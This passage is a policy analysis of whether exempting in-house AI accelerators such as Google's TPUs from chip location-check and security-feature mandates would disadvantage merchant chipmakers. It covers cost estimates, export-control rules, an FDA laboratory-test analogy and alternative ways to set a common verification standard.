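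An add-on module could supply a protected key to chips that lack one, or a meter that firmware could not implement securely. Google sells complete TPU systems, so it could install and seal a module in each rack before shipping, which is much easier than sending technicians to find chips that have already shipped. But a module in the network card would miss most of the traffic inside a pod. A thief could also take the chips out of the rack, unless the chips were designed not to run without the module, which would require support in the chip or its firmware.

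A ban on selling exempt chip generations would be the easiest rule to write. Google could use such chips itself or rent out access to them, but would have to destroy them when it was done with them. The ban would need to cover leases and joint ventures, or companies would restructure their sales to avoid it. It would also need a bankruptcy procedure, because a court might otherwise order the chips sold to the highest bidder. Applying the ban to Ironwood today would interrupt contracts that customers have signed and lenders have financed. If it covered only chips whose design begins after the rule, each company would have a clear choice between including the features and giving up the right to sell.

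Chips already in service or in stock should get firmware updates before any transfer, and a sealed module if they have no protected key. If neither works, the designer should keep or destroy them. For designs that begin after the rule takes effect, the government could require at least a protected key and the circuits for any feature that has passed independent tests, and ban the sale of chips without them. Under the exemption, Google could then leave these features switched off in TPUs in its custody, but it would have to build them into any generation it might want to sell.

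## Whether an exemption would distort competition

Under the conditional exemption, Google could leave location checks switched off in the TPUs it kept, while Nvidia would have to supply working checks with the GPUs it sold. Google and Amazon are among Nvidia's largest customers, but they also compete with it by renting out their own chips as well as Nvidia's. The exemption would therefore put lighter requirements on some of Nvidia's rivals than on Nvidia.

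Competitive neutrality is the principle that a rule should not favor one supplier over another that poses the same risk. Merchant chipmakers could reasonably argue that the exemption violates it. They would have to pay to design the features, testing might delay their launches, and they might lose customers who distrusted hardware that reports its location. Google would avoid these burdens by designing a chip for itself. Other large buyers would then have one more reason to build their own chips, and computing would shift to the chips with the fewest built-in checks. Start-ups that sell chips would have to meet the same requirements as Nvidia with far less revenue.

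Supporters of the exemption can reply that chips kept in-house carry different risks from chips that are sold. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company, and its location would not reveal which. A TPU that Google keeps has no resellers who could pass it to a shell company. Google would also have to register clusters, report training runs and admit auditors, while a company that only sells chips would not. If both companies faced a similar total burden and provided similar assurance, the rule could be neutral even though their chips had different features.

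The point about Google's extra duties is weaker than it looks because Google also owns a great many Nvidia GPUs and would owe the same reports and audits for them. Google would pay for both the feature and the audit on a GPU, but only for the audit on a TPU. Supporters of the exemption therefore have to rely on the difference in risk. A GPU is riskier on its way to Google and easier to resell afterwards, but Google guards both chips equally well once they are installed.

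### What each side would pay

Nobody has published an estimate of the full cost per chip of the proposed features. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate it for the Chip Security Act, because it does not count the conditions of an export license as a mandate on companies. It expected companies to spend less than $214 million a year in total on a separate requirement in the bill to hand over information on request.

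The table converts some partial estimates into costs per chip for two hypothetical companies: a large merchant chipmaker that sells 5 million chips per generation at $40,000 each, and a start-up that sells 10,000. The $40,000 price is in the range commonly reported for Nvidia's recent models.

| Cost | Basis | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers for location checks | $12.5 million a year, the top of the range of published estimates | $2.50 a year for the large chipmaker |
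| Developing a new hardware feature | $100 million, the top of Petrie and Aarne's range for their research program | $20 for the large chipmaker, $10,000 for the start-up |
| Launching six months late | Rival chips improve by 1.6 times a year | About $8,400 |
| Auditing an in-house fleet | Assumed: $1 million a year at each of 20 sites, for a million chips | $20 a year |

The audit figure is a guess, but probably not a low one. The IAEA spends around €150 million a year on safeguards at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of about €115,000 each. At $20 a year, audits would cost $120 per chip over six years, compared with $15 for the landmark servers, so the operator of an in-house fleet would bear the larger cost. Both amounts are well below 1% of the price of a merchant chip. Stricter site security would add to the operator's costs and a sealed enclosure to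 the chipmaker's, but there is no reliable estimate of either.

A delay would cost much more than the parts. If performance for a given price grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the rate quoted earlier for performance per watt, rival chips will offer about 26% more performance for the same price after six months. A chipmaker that launched six months late would have to cut its price by about a fifth to compete. A government could avoid most of this cost by accepting firmware at first and announcing hardware requirements several generations ahead.

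Fixed costs fall hardest on the smallest sellers. A $100 million development program would barely affect Nvidia but could put a start-up out of business. An open design such as Caliptra would help, since start-ups could share the cost of a protected key. Without such help, a requirement could leave Nvidia with fewer competitors even if Nvidia opposed it.

The cost of distrust is the hardest to estimate, but even a small loss of sales would cost more than the landmark servers. At a gross margin of 75%, roughly Nvidia's, a $40,000 chip earns $30,000 in gross profit, so losing 1% of sales would cost as much as a feature that added $300 to the cost of every chip. ITI (2025), a trade association of technology companies, warned Congress that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as tracking-free. According to Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains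 industry support*, six companies that track sensitive shipments wrote a letter supporting the act, predicting that verification would instead speed up export approvals and increase sales. Both groups have a commercial interest in the answer, and neither prediction has been tested by a mandate.

Google may gain little from an exemption limited to location checks. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, who said the company already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security purposes. The exemption would still save Google the cost of proving those locations to the government.

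### When a burden would change the choice to build

Companies had strong reasons to design their own chips before anyone proposed these features. Google's engineers have described a 2013 forecast that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing the company's data centers had to do. Amazon advertises Trainium2 as offering 30% to 40% better price-performance than its GPU-based servers. Microsoft said in January 2026 that Maia 200 delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using.

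These are promotional claims, but they give a sense of scale. With 30% more performance per dollar, the same work costs about 23% less. On a $40,000 merchant chip, that saves about $9,200. A company has to set this saving against the fixed cost of designing a chip, so building pays only if the company needs at least

chips = D / (s + b)

where *D* is the fixed cost of the design, *s* is the saving per chip and *b* is the extra burden that a rule puts on merchant chips alone. The next table assumes that *D* is $1 billion.

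| Extra burden on each merchant chip | Chips needed before building pays |
|---|---|
| None | 109,000 |
| $60 | 108,000 |
| $1,000 | 98,000 |
| $8,400, equivalent to a six-month delay | 57,000 |

A $60 feature would hardly change any company's decision about whether to design its own chips. The added cost would have to reach about $1,000 per chip, or 2.5% of the chip's price, to lower the break-even point by a tenth. Even then, it would matter only to a company that needed around 100,000 chips. Google and Amazon need far more than that and would build their own with or without the exemption. A six-month delay could persuade a company that needed 80,000 chips to start its own design, and an AI developer or a second-tier cloud company might need that many.

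A company that already has a design has already spent *D*, so it only has to consider the saving on each new rack. An exemption would raise that saving from $9,200 to $9,260 per chip. Other limits probably matter more than this $60 difference, such as how many chips TSMC can make and how many customers insist on Nvidia's software.

The exemption's effect would also be hard to see in market data. Analysts expected shipments of custom chips to grow much faster than those of merchant GPUs in 2026, when no American law required governance features in either. If custom chips started with a quarter of the market, the projected growth rates would raise their share to 29% in a year. A regulator that found a similar rise after imposing a mandate could not assume that the exemption had caused it.

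### What the companies have asked for

The chip industry's public objections concern feasibility and trust more than competitive neutrality. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms and argues that rushing to require complex and costly features could undermine global trust in American chips. This objection applies to built-in features in general, so extending them to TPUs would not answer it.

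Nvidia has objected most strongly to off-switches. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that its chief security officer, David Reber, compared such features to the Clipper Chip, a failed 1990s US plan for encryption hardware that the government could unlock. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the act says it must not be read as requiring an off-switch.

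By the end of 2026, Nvidia was more willing to accept location checks. It provides its Fleet Intelligence tool for free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). TechRadar adds that Nvidia plans physical inspections after shipments arrive and supports legislation to authorize the new limits on remote access. Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds, the group closest to the known smuggling routes, to use the tool, but not American ones. Because this requirement depends on who holds the chip, it is harder for Nvidia to argue that a neutral rule must treat every holder alike.

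The cloud companies' clearest intervention was Microsoft and Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to countries such as China. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* calls this a rare public split between Nvidia and two of its largest customers. Particle News' *Microsoft and Amazon Line Up Behind GAIN AI Act* reports that American buyers would have had 15 days to claim the chips. The bill would also have let designated cloud providers move chips abroad without individual licenses.

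Nvidia said the bill would distort the market, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) expressed serious concerns in a letter to congressional leaders. According to Eastland, Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that kept the bill out of the annual defense package. Microsoft and Amazon may have had security reasons for their position, but the bill would also have given them earlier access to chips and easier transfers. Lawmakers should expect similar lobbying over any exemption for in-house accelerators.

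### An advantage that depends on headquarters

The remote-access rule of November 2026 already exempts US-headquartered recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil from the license that other recipients need, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. When BIS reviews those other recipients' applications, it considers how well the destination enforces export controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

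Suppose that a Malaysian cloud company and Amazon both want to serve a bank in Kuala Lumpur. The Malaysian company has to wait for a license to receive Nvidia GPUs, and as a foreign neocloud it also has to install Nvidia's location software. Amazon can install either GPUs or Trainium chips without a license. The rule therefore favors American operators, and can favor in-house accelerators only indirectly. If the bank decides not to wait and chooses Amazon, Nvidia loses a sale to the Malaysian company, and Amazon may fill the order with Trainium. An American neocloud could also win the bank's business with Nvidia chips, which limits this effect.

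BIS can defend the distinction by pointing to the known smuggling routes in Asia, but a well-guarded Malaysian data center poses less risk than a poorly guarded American one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also abolished the Data Center Validated End-User program, which had let foreign data centers receive chips without individual licenses if the US government approved them in advance. A neutral rule would have kept some such route, so that an operator could earn lighter treatment by proving its security.

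The rule also treats chip designers differently depending on where they are headquartered. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers headquartered in some countries, including Israel, cannot become authorized, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those not already approved. An independent Israeli start-up could therefore face delays. Amazon, some of whose chip designers also work in Israel, would presumably avoid them because it is an American company.

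### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

American medical regulators have argued over a similar exemption for decades. A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single clinical laboratory designs, makes and uses. A manufacturer usually needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling test kits to laboratories. The FDA long maintained that medical device law also covered laboratories' own tests, but generally chose not to enforce that law against them.

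The laboratories were still regulated. Under a separate 1988 law, inspectors normally visit every two years to check a laboratory's staff, procedures and accuracy, but they do not decide in advance whether a new test is medically useful. The kit resembles a merchant chip with required features, and the laboratory's own test resembles an in-house accelerator whose operator must admit auditors.

Companies under the stricter rules complained, and in 2008 the biotechnology company Genentech petitioned the FDA to hold both kinds of test to the same standards when doctors used them to choose treatments. Most early laboratory-developed tests were simple and served local patients, but by then large laboratories were accepting samples by mail from across the country. Because they still used each test in only one laboratory, they stayed under the lighter rules while running a national business. Cloud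 rental could extend an exemption for accelerators in the same way, because a TPU can stay in Google's building while people use it from all over the world.

Theranos, a blood-testing company, showed both the danger of this arrangement and the value of inspecting operators. From 2013 it sold most of its tests to the public without FDA review by treating them as laboratory-developed. Inspectors found serious failures at its California laboratory in late 2015, after a former employee complained and newspapers reported doubts about its technology. By then, patients had relied on the tests for about two years. Regulators revoked the laboratory's certificate in 2016, and Theranos corrected or withdrew tens of thousands of results.

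In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end the special treatment in five stages over four years. The FDA estimated the cost at roughly $0.6 billion to $3.6 billion a year. To limit disruption, it planned not to require the new premarket review for most tests already in use. Laboratory associations sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule. The court held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, not a device, and that Congress had given its regulation to the agency in charge of laboratory inspections. The FDA did not appeal, and it restored the old wording of its regulation that September.

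The decision would not protect a TPU from a law on chip features, since a TPU is a manufactured object. It is more relevant to BIS's attempt to treat a change of cloud customer as a transfer of the chip, which also extends a law about products to a service.

The FDA's history is a stronger warning about how to create an exemption. The agency believed it could reverse its policy of restraint, but laboratories built a large industry under that policy and then persuaded a court that the agency had never had the power it had chosen not to use. An exemption for in-house accelerators would be easier to end if Congress wrote it into a statute, along with the events that would end it. If a regulator merely declined to enforce a general requirement against Google, the next regulator might be unable to start enforcing it.

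### Three ways to treat competitors alike

The most obvious remedy is to require the same feature in every chip. This would remove the incentive to build chips in-house to avoid the feature, but it would not provide the same assurance, because Google would be vouching for its own TPUs, while the GPUs it runs are vouched for by Nvidia. Google would also have to spend money on location checks for chips whose location hardly anyone doubts. The remedy makes more sense for a meter under a treaty, where the operator is one of the parties under suspicion, but an outside body would still have to hold some of the keys.

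A government could help start-ups by applying hardware requirements only to designers whose chips exceeded a certain combined TPP in a year, whether they sold the chips or kept them. Google and Nvidia would both be well above any sensible threshold, so it would not favor either. Ten thousand chips with the H100's rating have a combined TPP of about 158 million, so a threshold of 200 million would spare the start-up in the earlier example the $10,000 cost per chip.

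Thresholds work better for overseeing large training runs than for preventing smuggling. A few hundred diverted chips can matter to an export regulator, and smugglers might turn to a start-up's chips if those were the only ones without location checks. So start-ups would still need to check their customers and record serial numbers, which cost much less than new circuits. A company close to the threshold might also limit production or split in two to stay below it, so regulators would have to add up the output of companies under common ownership.

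The remaining option is to require the same verified result and let each company choose how to reach it. Suppose the standard were a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1% of a company's chips each quarter, which takes about 300 random checks. If Google had a million TPUs at 20 sites, inspectors could finish in 20 visits. If a merchant chipmaker had a million chips spread evenly across 500 customer sites, the same 300 checks would require visits to about 226 sites. At $10,000 a visit, the quarterly cost would be $200,000 for Google and about $2.3 million for the merchant chipmaker. The merchant chipmaker would probably prefer location software, while Google might choose inspections. Their chips would have different features even though both companies had met the same standard.

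This approach would also solve the problem of GPUs housed beside TPUs. Google's inspectors could count both, and Nvidia would not need to run location checks on GPUs that Google had already accounted for. The regulator could still require more frequent counts of the GPUs because they are easier to resell. Lighter treatment would depend on evidence of custody, so a foreign operator or a specialized cloud company could qualify on the same terms as Google.

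The Chip Security Act already comes close to this approach, since it leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. But it sets no minimum level of certainty for each method. A signed letter from an executive and a random count of serial numbers could both qualify, and companies would lobby for the cheaper one. The department would need to publish a detection standard and have outsiders test whether each method met it. US export law already uses outside testers in a narrower setting, requiring an independent laboratory to review every shipment of certain advanced chips before it leaves for China (Federal Register, 2026).

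For preventing diversion, holding every company to the same standard of proof is fairer than requiring identical hardware, and probably cheaper. This approach works less well for limits on training, because nobody yet has a way to check how Google uses its own TPUs that is as reliable as counting them. Until one exists, a regulator that accepted different evidence from different companies could not reliably judge whether the evidence was equally good.
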